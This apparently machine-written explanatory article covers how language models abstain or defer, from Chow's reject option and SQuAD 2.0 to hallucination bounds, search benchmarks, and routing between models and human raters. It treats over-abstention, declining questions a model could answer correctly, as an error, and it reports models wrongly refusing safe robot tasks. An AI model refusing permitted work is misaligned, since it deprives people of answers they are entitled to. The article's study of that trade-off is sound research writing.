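# Abstention and Deferral by Language Models

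## What it means for a language model to abstain or defer

Abstention and deferral are two ways for an automated system to avoid giving a wrong answer. A system abstains when it gives no definite answer and tells the user so, for example by saying "I don't know". It defers when it passes the case to someone else, usually a person, who then decides. The idea dates back to work in the 1950s on machines that read printed characters. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, took it up much later. The problem became pressing once companies released chat assistants to the public, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that try to answer questions on almost any subject.

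Suppose a customer asks an insurer's chat assistant, "Does my policy cover the water damage in my cellar?" The assistant can answer that the policy covers the damage up to £5,000. It can decline to answer, saying that it does not know. It can ask which policy the customer holds and whether the water came from a burst pipe or from the river. Or it can pass the conversation to a claims handler.

Declining to answer is the simplest form of abstention. The customer gets only a warning to look elsewhere, which is still better than a false yes. Asking for missing information is a temporary abstention, because the question has no single answer until the customer supplies two more facts. When the assistant defers, the claims handler decides, so the outcome depends on the handler's skill, time and access to files. If the assistant declines a question it would have answered correctly, it deprives the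 customer of a good answer, a mistake that researchers call over-abstention.

### Why fluent text can be false

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 70% and "Sydney" 20% (the figures are invented). If the program picks at random according to these probabilities, about one answer in five will be "Sydney", in a sentence as grammatical as the correct one.

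No step in this procedure compares the sentence with the facts. Developers train the network further on good answers and human ratings, and many systems search the web or a set of documents before they reply. Both make true answers more likely, but the model still writes from the sentence patterns it has learned, so its false sentences are as fluent as its true ones.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on abstention in language models, lists responses that sound too certain among the models' known faults. It cites experiments in which models seldom expressed doubt even when their answers were wrong. The wording of an answer is therefore a poor guide to whether the model should have abstained.

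### Scores, thresholds and what they leave out

Most systems that can decline rely on a confidence score, a number meant to rise with the chance that an answer is right. The score may come from the model's word probabilities, from the agreement among several attempts at the same question, or from a second program trained to spot errors. The operator sets a threshold, and the system declines or defers when the score falls below it. Answering only the cases with a high enough score is called selective prediction.

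The table shows ten answers from an imaginary assistant, in order of confidence, with the threshold at 0.70.

| Answer | Confidence score | Right or wrong | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | right | answers |
| 2 | 0.94 | right | answers |
| 3 | 0.91 | right | answers |
| 4 | 0.86 | wrong | answers |
| 5 | 0.82 | right | answers |
| 6 | 0.74 | right | answers |
| 7 | 0.63 | wrong | withholds |
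| 8 | 0.55 | right | withholds |
| 9 | 0.41 | wrong | withholds |
| 10 | 0.30 | wrong | withholds |

The assistant answers six of the ten questions, so its coverage, the share of all cases that it answers itself, is 60%. One of those six answers is wrong, so its selective error, the share of wrong answers among the cases it answers, is one in six, or about 17%. Much of the literature calls this selective risk. Without a threshold, coverage would be 100% and the error 40%. The threshold withholds three wrong answers and one right one, answer 8.

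Neither coverage nor selective error means much alone. An assistant that answers only one question in a thousand has a selective error of zero if that answer is right. In the table, a threshold of 0.90 removes the last mistake, but it lowers coverage to 30% and withholds three right answers. A stricter threshold can even raise selective error. At 0.85 the assistant answers only the first four questions, and its selective error rises from 17% to 25%. Answer 4 is wrong but has a high score, so any threshold high enough to withhold it also withholds right answers with lower scores. Only the order of the scores matters here, so halving all ten scores and the threshold would let the same six answers through.

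### The reject option

Engineers studied this trade-off long before chat assistants existed. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, applied statistical decision theory to machines that read printed characters, some of them worn or blurred. The designer assigns weights to the consequences of the machine's decisions, and the best machine has the lowest expected loss. Chow also tried another criterion, the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate, which amounts to the lowest selective error at a fixed coverage. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described the optimum rule for rejecting and gave a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection.

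Chow's rule, as given in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), is to reject a case when even the most likely label has a probability below a set threshold. The threshold depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. If a rejection is a fifth as bad, the machine should label a case only when it is at least 80% sure. When machines read hand-printed forms, a clerk typed in whatever the classifier had rejected, which kept errors out of the records but slowed the work. *Learning with Rejection* gives later examples of the same tradeoff, such as ordering more medical tests for a patient or transferring a caller from an automated phone line to a representative.

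A model with a reject option has two parts, a predictor and a rejector, and outputs either the predictor's answer or a special symbol for "rejected". *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for rejecting. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the right answer in some region of its task. This can happen because the input is ambiguous, such as a smudge that could be a 1 or a 7, in which case more training data will not help. It can also happen because the model is too simple for the task. In novelty rejection, the input is unlike anything in the training data, such as a Greek letter given to a model trained on digits.

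The rejector can also go before the predictor, after it, or inside it. A rejector placed before the predictor filters out unfamiliar input. It works with any predictor but cannot learn from the predictor's mistakes. A rejector placed after the predictor uses the output and its confidence score, as the threshold in the table does, and is only as good as that score. Designers can instead build rejection into the predictor as one more possible output. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that training can then adjust both parts to each other, but that this may require a new learning algorithm and makes it impossible to separate the effects of the two parts.

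### Questions without an answer

In NLP, the turning point was a reading comprehension test. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) pairs paragraphs from articles with questions about them. In the original version, every paragraph contained the answers to its questions, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that seemed most related to the question. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) therefore added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer to create SQuAD 2.0.

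Crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a phrase of the right type to serve as a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph on the Endangered Species Act mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales and, just after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The crowdworker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph does not give, and a careless reader will answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act. Other questions are unanswerable because of an inserted "never", an antonym or a swapped date. The researchers checked 100 of the unanswerable questions by hand and found that 7 did have an answer, so some of the labels are wrong.

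The researchers tested three systems, each of which estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when that probability passed a threshold. They scored the systems by F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the system's answer and those of the reference answer. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns full marks and any answer earns zero. The best system scored 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9, since nearly half the test questions had no answer. On the old version of SQuAD, the same design had scored 85.8, only 5.4 points below people. These systems date from 2018 and were built for this one task, so their scores are no guide to current models. The comparison between the two versions still shows that a system can score close to people when every question has an answer and fall far behind them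 when some have none.

When systems or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible wrong answer that the crowdworker had planted. Unanswerable questions that a program generated, for example by pairing a question with a different paragraph from the same article, were much easier to detect. A system's score for abstaining therefore depends heavily on whether crowdworkers or programs wrote the questions.

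SQuAD 2.0 covers only one reason to abstain, which is that the paragraph doesn't contain the answer. A model can also fail on questions that others find easy. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) distinguished these cases and applied selective prediction to neural question answering, aiming to have a system abstain whenever its own answer would be wrong. The distinction matters when building a test, because a question that the paragraph cannot answer stays unanswerable however good models become, while researchers have to identify the questions a model would get wrong again for each new model.

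### Bringing in the person

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, regardless of who receives the case. But if the four withheld cases in the table go to a claims handler, the number of wrong answers depends on how well the handler does. The insurer ends up with one wrong answer in ten if the handler gets all four right, but four in ten if the handler gets only one right, which is as many as the assistant would have produced unaided.

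*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) used the name "learning to defer" for training a rule that decides whether to send a case to a person by comparing how likely the model and the person are to be right. The paper gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on the form without pigment. If the model deferred based only on its own uncertainty, it would pass every such case to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the patient is better off with the model's unreliable prediction. The experiments used simulated decision-makers because data on real ones were hard to get.

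Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained the predictor and the rejector together from samples of an expert's decisions. One of their tasks was detecting hate speech and offensive language. They cite content moderation on platforms such as Facebook as a practical example, where an algorithm filters out obvious violations and human moderators screen the rest.

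### From withheld labels to "I don't know"

In all this work up to about 2022, the model chose from a fixed set of labels or phrases in a paragraph, and separate code compared a score with a threshold to decide whether to withhold the result. A chat model produces free text, so it can abstain by writing "I don't know", which makes rejection part of the predictor itself.

Researchers then have to recognise abstentions in a model's replies. Wen and colleagues adopt a list of five forms: the model writes that it cannot help, disputes the question, presents several views without favouring any, answers cautiously with a disclaimer about risk, or declines to give a specific answer for lack of knowledge or certainty. If the model ignores the question or answers a different one, they count the reply as a failure to follow instructions. Researchers identify abstentions by searching for key phrases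 or by having a person or a second model read each reply.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced SelfAware, a set of 1,032 unanswerable and 2,337 answerable questions. The unanswerable questions came from 2,858 candidates collected from websites such as Quora. Three analysts judged the candidates separately, and only those that all three considered unanswerable were kept.

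Thresholds are also still used. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and deferred a problem to a person whenever the working exceeded a set length. On 500 of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, deferring 7.5% of them cut the error of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B-A22B from about 3% to about 1% on the problems it kept. Using the same signal did not help OpenAI's o3. Zellinger and Thomson also assume that the person answers every question instantly and perfectly. Their result is therefore a selective error at 92.5% coverage, and it does not show how well the model and a real mathematician would do together.

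### Three grounds for abstaining

Wen and colleagues group the reasons for abstaining into three categories: the query, the model's knowledge and human values. A query may be ambiguous or incomplete, may come with too little context or contradictory context, or may be one that no person or model could answer. The cellar question falls into this category until the customer names the policy. The second category covers sound questions that the model is likely to get wrong, for example because the insurer changed its terms after the model was trained. The third covers requests for dangerous help, threats to privacy or fairness, and questions that treat the model as a person with opinions of its own.

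The survey's formula assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of three grounds: how far the query can be answered, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response accord with human values. If any of the three is 0, the system abstains completely. If all are 1, it answers. For other combinations, the designer must supply a function that combines the numbers, such as a weighted average or a set of thresholds. The formula separates the reasons for abstaining well, but it leaves the designer the hard decision of how much doubt is too much. It also shows why a confidence score alone is not enough, since a model may be quite sure of its answer to a question that has none, an error the decoys in SQuAD 2.0 were designed to expose.

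Whether a difficulty lies in the query or in the model's knowledge also depends on the system. If the customer's policy is attached to the conversation, a question about it no longer lacks context, and a correct answer depends on whether the model reads the policy correctly.

A model may also abstain because answering would conflict with human values. A model asked how to make a poison may be able to answer correctly, but more knowledge would not give it a better reason to reply. In a test of harmful requests, a correct answer counts as a failure. Refusing harmful requests is therefore a different problem from declining for lack of knowledge, information or skill, and the discussion below leaves it aside. The two can look the same in a model's output, since "I can't help with that" can express either.

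Abstention can also be full or partial. In full abstention the model gives no answer. In partial abstention it declines to commit but still offers an answer, for example by saying that it cannot tell but supposes the policy covers the cellar. Wen and colleagues note that the usual statistical measures deal only with full abstention, and suggest a weighted score for the mixed cases. If the assistant in the table had given answers 7 to 10 with "I'm not sure, but" in front of each, counting them as abstentions would leave coverage at 60% and selective error at 17%. Counting them as answers would raise coverage to 100% and error to 40%, the same as with no threshold. Which count is fair depends on whether people treat a hedged reply as an answer, as a customer does when they hire a builder because the assistant said "I suppose so".

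## Why language models cannot answer everything

A language model can be unable to answer a question because of the question itself or because the model lacks something it needs. It often hallucinates in these cases, meaning that it presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. A stronger model removes some of the causes and web search removes others, but a few remain no matter what developers build.

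| Cause | Example question | Would a more capable model help? | Would web search help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer, or none exists | "Which number will come up on the next spin of this roulette wheel?" | No, unless research can settle the question | No, unless someone has since published an answer |
| The question lacks a needed detail | "Does my policy cover the water damage in my cellar?" | Only to notice the gap and ask | No |
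| The question rests on a false premise | "What are the names of the 15 Elves of San Salami?" | Only to notice the mistake | Only to check the premise |
| The fact is newer than the training text, or private | "What did my insurer change in its terms last week?" | No | Yes for published facts, no for private ones |
| The training text rarely or never mentions the fact | "What was the title of this little-known scientist's dissertation?" | In part | Yes, if a page gives the fact and the model reads it correctly |
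| The task exceeds the model's skill | "How many times does the letter D occur in DEEPSEEK?" | Often | Seldom |

No future model will predict the outcome of a spin on a fair roulette wheel, but somebody may yet solve an open problem in mathematics. A test question that counts as unanswerable today can therefore become answerable later.

When a question lacks a detail, usually only the user can supply it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets a reply about mobile phones. The paper leaves such cases out of its theory because nobody could spot the error from the question and the reply alone.

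Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a text beginning "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" may have no true continuation. A capable model can object to the premise, and a search that finds no such elves gives it grounds to do so, but neither the model nor the search can produce the names.

A model's training text ends on some date, so even a very capable model cannot recall what people wrote afterwards. If a customer asks an assistant about an insurer's new terms, for example, the assistant can find them with a search if the insurer has posted them. The customer's own claims file is not public, so the assistant needs access to the insurer's records to answer questions about it.

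Language models can get rare facts wrong even when those facts are old and public. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chat systems, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout gave three different titles, all wrong, and the years 2002, 2005 and 2007 instead of 2001.

The same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word in pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably found the single D. Solving this problem took more skill, and a search would not have helped. Other tasks, such as reading a well-encrypted message without the key, would take too much computation for even the most capable program on an ordinary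 computer.

### A floor under the errors of a base model

The most developed theory concerns rare facts. It applies to base models, which developers have not yet trained further on good answers and human ratings. Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain conditions, a base model must produce false statements at some minimum rate even if every sentence in its training text is true.

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a sentence about a woman called Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that makes up whole sentences like this will nearly always write false ones, because far more such lunches are possible than ever took place. Facts like this are arbitrary, meaning that no rule lets anyone work them out from other facts. The paper's proof gives no reason to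 expect errors on systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which a model can get right by learning the rule.

The main condition is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to generated text. The statements that a calibrated model produces with a probability of one in a million should each make up, on average, about one in a million of the statements people write.

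The minimum error rate depends on how many facts are missing from the training text. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much is missing from a sample by counting the things that appear in it only once. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species in the log, Turing's estimate is that about 20% of the birds she sees next will belong to species she has not logged.

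Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. One million well-known people appear 80 times each, and 20 million others appear once. The statements about people who appear once make up 20% of the total. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements will concern people the training text never mentioned.

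For people whose birthdays never appeared in its training data, the model has no basis for preferring one date to another. Any date it names has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, ignoring leap years. If it generates birthdays for the same mix of people as in the training data, about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of its statements will be false. The model may have perfectly memorized the birthdays that appeared once, since the calculation uses them only to estimate how many never appeared.

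The theorem in Kalai and colleagues makes this exact. With probability of at least 99%, a base model trained on N such statements satisfies

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person and δ measures how far the model departs from calibration. With 100 million statements, the two middle terms take off 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a calibrated model errs at least 18.0% of the time. The theorem also guarantees that some calibrated model errs at most 20.1% of the time, so the bound is close to the best possible. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the floor drops to 7.7%, because Turing's estimate is less certain for a smaller sample.

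Ordinary training pushes a base model towards calibration. Suppose the statements a model rates as likely make up 60% of its output but only 50% of real text. Scaling down their probabilities would make the model a better predictor, so training that rewards prediction tends to close the gap. A base model also rarely stops to admit ignorance, because the people who wrote its training text rarely did.

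Kalai and colleagues derived their result from a test of whether statements are valid, in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can be used to classify the statements by accepting those to which it gives a probability above some cut-off. The researchers proved that a model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate on this test, minus two corrections. For example, if a person is missing from the training text, a calibrated model might give each possible birthday a probability of 1/365. The cut-off is 1/364, so this method rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies all the true statements, which make up 50% of the test. Doubling that error rate and subtracting a correction of 2/364 gives a lower bound of 99.5% on the rate of false output. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

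The same reasoning applies when a model lacks skill. Many language models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from only the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. It errs at least half the time across the "she" and "he" versions of the sentence.

The minimum rate at which a calibrated model invents facts depends on the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of all posts about who ate what, where and when might occur only once in the training text. A calibrated model would then invent about half of the posts of this kind that it writes. They expect most research articles to appear several times, since authors list them on their own pages and other articles cite them. The theorem therefore does not explain why models invent references, which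 they are notorious for doing. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may lack the capacity to store so many titles. If so, looking titles up in a database would help, even if the database were built only from the training text.

As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a "fact" in Kalai and Vempala's proof is any statement that can occur in the source of the training text. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. Falsehoods in the source would count as facts, so Kalai and Vempala assume that the source has no errors. Real training text contains many errors that models can repeat, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than the minimum set by the proof.

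### What "I don't know" changes

Neither proof shows that models must hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result that way, and Kalai and colleagues describe a simple counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers never hallucinates if it answers only what these cover and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem implies that such a program must be a poorly calibrated predictor of text, and it is, because people do not write "I don't know" after most questions.

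In research on abstention, "calibrated" usually means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model that is calibrated in this sense can still decline to answer. If it replies "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthday, it departs from the statistics of its training text but does not overstate its confidence.

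A model that declines questions covers fewer of them, and the database program can answer almost nothing outside its fixed list. Kalai and colleagues cite other researchers' proofs of a similar trade-off. For broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

Chat models do not reliably abstain even when a user gives them the option. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues partly blame tests that reward guessing.

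Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a different definition and reach the opposite conclusion. They represent the truth as a computable function that gives the correct output for every input, and they count any difference between a model's output and the function's as a hallucination. They use results from learning theory to show that no language model can learn every such function, so any model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate.

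Proofs of this kind rely on a diagonal argument. Given a list of all the models that anyone could build, we can define a function that disagrees with model 1 on input 1, with model 2 on input 2, and so on. Each model is therefore wrong about at least one input. But the function is designed to cause that one error, so the proof doesn't show how often a model errs on the questions people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that such errors can be made very rare even though they can't be eliminated.

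Xu and colleagues' definition also does not allow for abstention. If the correct output is a date, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination because it differs from that date. The database program is not a general problem solver either, so this counterexample does not contradict their theorem. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that models need outside help, such as document retrieval or human intervention. That may be good advice, but the theorem only weakly supports the part about documents, because a model with a fixed set of documents attached is still a computer program and the same proof applies to it.

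### What web search leaves unsolved

Experiments can measure how much a search helps in practice. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. The researchers told the models under test to cite a source for every factual claim.

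An automated judge then looked up the sources, reading the full text where it could. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source did not support the claim. For example, one model claimed that the questions in the SimpleQA benchmark cover "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited a real paper on the benchmark, but according to that paper, the answers must not change over time. For programming, the judge counted a whole response as a hallucination if it used a package or function that does not exist. To save money, the researchers ran only 100 questions in each of the other three subjects and checked up to five claims per response.

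The table gives the percentage of hallucinations for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
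| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average for Opus 4.5, mostly by improving its answers to the research and medical questions. But with search, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse at programming, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions.

Search reduced reference errors more than content errors. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with wrong references from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues say this is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

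More capable models did better. Without search, the average fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in its family, to 71.8% for the full GPT-5. Reasoning helped some models, but more reasoning did not always help further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 went from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed around 45% at every setting.

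In the three subjects with citations, the error rate rose as conversations got longer. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and found that 3% to 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. In programming, the error rate fell from turn to turn as users moved from "build X" to "fix this function".

These figures count a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so they do not measure the share of statements that are false. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult questions. The judge is fallible too, and in a check of about 120 claims from the research questions, it agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The rate covers only the claims a model makes, so, like selective error, it does not penalise a model for leaving things out.

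The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, so the results describe models from around the end of 2025. Later models have improved but still have gaps. GPT-6 Astra has the best score, 44, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall scored from −100 to 100.

HalluHard includes a smaller experiment that compares rare facts with false premises. Some of its 350 short questions were about invented artworks and research papers, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as paintings in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models were more likely to decline when the item was invented, and had more trouble with the real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an invented title matches nothing in the training text, while an obscure one appears just often enough to prompt a guess. If so, models are most likely to guess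 about subjects they have only partly learned.

### Strong models and open problems

A model that cannot answer everything may still be very strong, as recent results in mathematics show. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The people who set the problems know the answers. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 98% on Tier 4, so the test can measure almost no further progress.

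A month earlier OpenAI had announced ten mathematical advances by the same model, including solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, said in Quanta Magazine that such models are dramatically changing mathematical research. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not disclose how many, so the model's success rate is unknown.

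Epoch AI's next benchmark also counted failures. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked 68 that he found interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026 (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. In the first results, published in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

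Astra disproved one conjecture with a counterexample after 15 hours and $218 of computing, and proved the other after 16 hours and $247. Further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups brought its total to 5 of 68, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Some of the failures may be due more to Lean than to the mathematics. An OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures with an 18-page proof, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

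Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the benchmark's results, already listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI had released that month. The score of 2 in 68 therefore describes one model in one set-up with a fixed budget, not what AI can do in mathematics without a budget limit.

The run also shows that a reliable checker can keep errors rare in a system that can decline. The Lean checker worked as a rejector placed after the predictor, withholding every attempt that was not a proof. Astra's coverage was 3%, and its selective error was close to zero, unless the checker had a bug or someone had mistranslated a problem into Lean. No such checker exists for a question about a flooded cellar, so the assistant has to rely on an estimate of whether its answer is right.

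## Where people are right and models are wrong

Even when an assistant has good reason to doubt its answer about the flooded cellar, passing the question to a claims handler helps only if people are right often enough on the cases the model gets wrong. Researchers measure this by giving people and models the same questions.

### Opportunity and override risk

Suppose an assistant and a claims handler answer the same 100 questions, and the assistant gets 80 right and the handler 70. Those scores could come from very different patterns of mistakes, as two invented cases show.

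| | Handler repeats the assistant's mistakes | Handler makes different mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 55 |
| Only the assistant right | 10 | 25 |
| Only the handler right | 0 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 5 |

Deferring can only do harm in the left-hand column. In the right-hand column, the handler could correct 15 of the assistant's 20 mistakes, despite being the weaker of the two.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) names the two middle rows. The opportunity is the share of cases where the person is right and the model is wrong, here 0% or 15%. The override risk, which the paper calls the risk, is the share where the model is right and the person is wrong, here 10% or 25%.

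A router is the rule that decides, case by case, whether the system uses the model's answer or the person's. A perfect router would pick a right answer whenever either of them had one. Write B for the share of cases that both get right, Ω for the opportunity and R for the override risk. The model's accuracy is then B + R, and the person's is B + Ω. The perfect router fails only when both are wrong, so

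perfect router's accuracy = B + R + Ω = model's accuracy + Ω

It beats the model by Ω and the person by R, so it beats the better of the two by the smaller of Ω and R. In the right-hand column it scores 95%, 15 points above the assistant and 25 above the handler.

Real routers make mistakes, and their accuracy follows from the same shares:

router's accuracy = model's accuracy + the part of Ω it hands over − the part of R it hands over

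Handing over a case that the assistant and the handler both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't change accuracy but still takes the handler's time. Handing over every case gives 80 + 15 − 25 = 70%, the handler's own score. Only the assistant is right in 25% of cases and only the handler in 15%, so a router that picks cases at random will lose accuracy on average. To gain accuracy, a router must hand over the cases that only the handler gets right at more than 25/15, or about 1.7, times the rate at which it hands over those that only the assistant gets right.

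### What crowd workers could correct

Shi and colleagues measured both shares on 3,957 questions from eight collections. They chose tasks similar to checking AI systems, such as judging whether a chat assistant's message was deceptive. They recruited 416 raters through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Some raters had help from a model, but the figures below are for those who did not. Three raters answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. The researchers used the most common of five answers for the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

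Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and the committees on 62.5%. The committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions (the opportunity), while Sonnet was right and the committees were wrong on 15.5% (the override risk). A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either has it, would therefore have scored 78.0%. With Gemini in place of Sonnet, the opportunity was 13.2%, the override risk 14.2% and the perfect router's score 76.6%.

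People and models still shared many mistakes. The committees were right 62.5% of the time overall, but only 36.7% of the time when Sonnet was wrong. If they had done as well on Sonnet's errors as they did overall, the opportunity would have been 21.7% (62.5% of Sonnet's 34.7% error rate).

Two models shared even more errors with each other than a model did with people. On the 3,163 test questions, the correlation in correctness was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 between a model and the human committees, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the two always fail together. A router that always chose correctly between Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9%, compared with 79.1% for one choosing between Sonnet and people. On seven of the eight collections, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

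Accuracy differs widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table gives the accuracy of Sonnet and the committees on the test questions, in percent. The last two columns give the perfect router's accuracy minus each side's.

| Task (collection) | Questions | Sonnet right | People right | Opportunity | Override risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark answers about cultures true or false (CulturalBench) | 1,227 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 10.9 | 12.7 |
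| Decide whether a household robot should do a task (SafeAgentBench) | 511 | 78.3 | 84.7 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Pick the chatbot reply that a user preferred (Attune) | 412 | 53.4 | 46.1 | 17.0 | 24.3 |
| Decide whether an AI's message is deceptive (Liar's Bench) | 371 | 46.6 | 46.9 | 14.9 | 14.6 |
| Answer factual questions that call for a search (FACTS) | 240 | 81.2 | 80.4 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Solve puzzles on logic, causes and humour (BBEH-Safety) | 238 | 49.2 | 39.9 | 11.3 | 20.6 |
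| Spot sabotage in an AI agent's work (SHADE-Arena) | 106 | 68.9 | about 61 | 16.0 | about 24 |
| Judge questions of bias and fairness (Diff-Aware) | 58 | 84.5 | 37.9 | 6.9 | 53.5 |

An operator who sent every robot task to people would have gained 6.4 points, but would have lost 46.6 points by doing the same with the fairness questions, which came from legislation and medical sources.

The perfect router's score can mislead because it also counts lucky guesses. If a coin replaced the committee and chose between the two replies in each Attune question, it would be right on about half of Sonnet's errors. That would be an opportunity of 23.3%, more than the 17.0% that people provided, but no real router could use it, because it couldn't predict which of the coin's answers would be right. A low correlation between people's errors and a model's is ambiguous for the same reason, since a coin's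 errors would also be uncorrelated with the model's. An opportunity is useful only to the extent that a router can predict which questions people will get right.

### Which mistakes people catch

On the robot tasks that spelled out the objects and actions involved, people were more cautious than Sonnet, and the difference is too regular to be luck. People refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe tasks that people accepted. People also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet wrongly refused one that people accepted. Overall, people were right in 49 of these 66 disagreements. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so it understates the value of people's caution wherever an unsafe act does more harm than a needless refusal.

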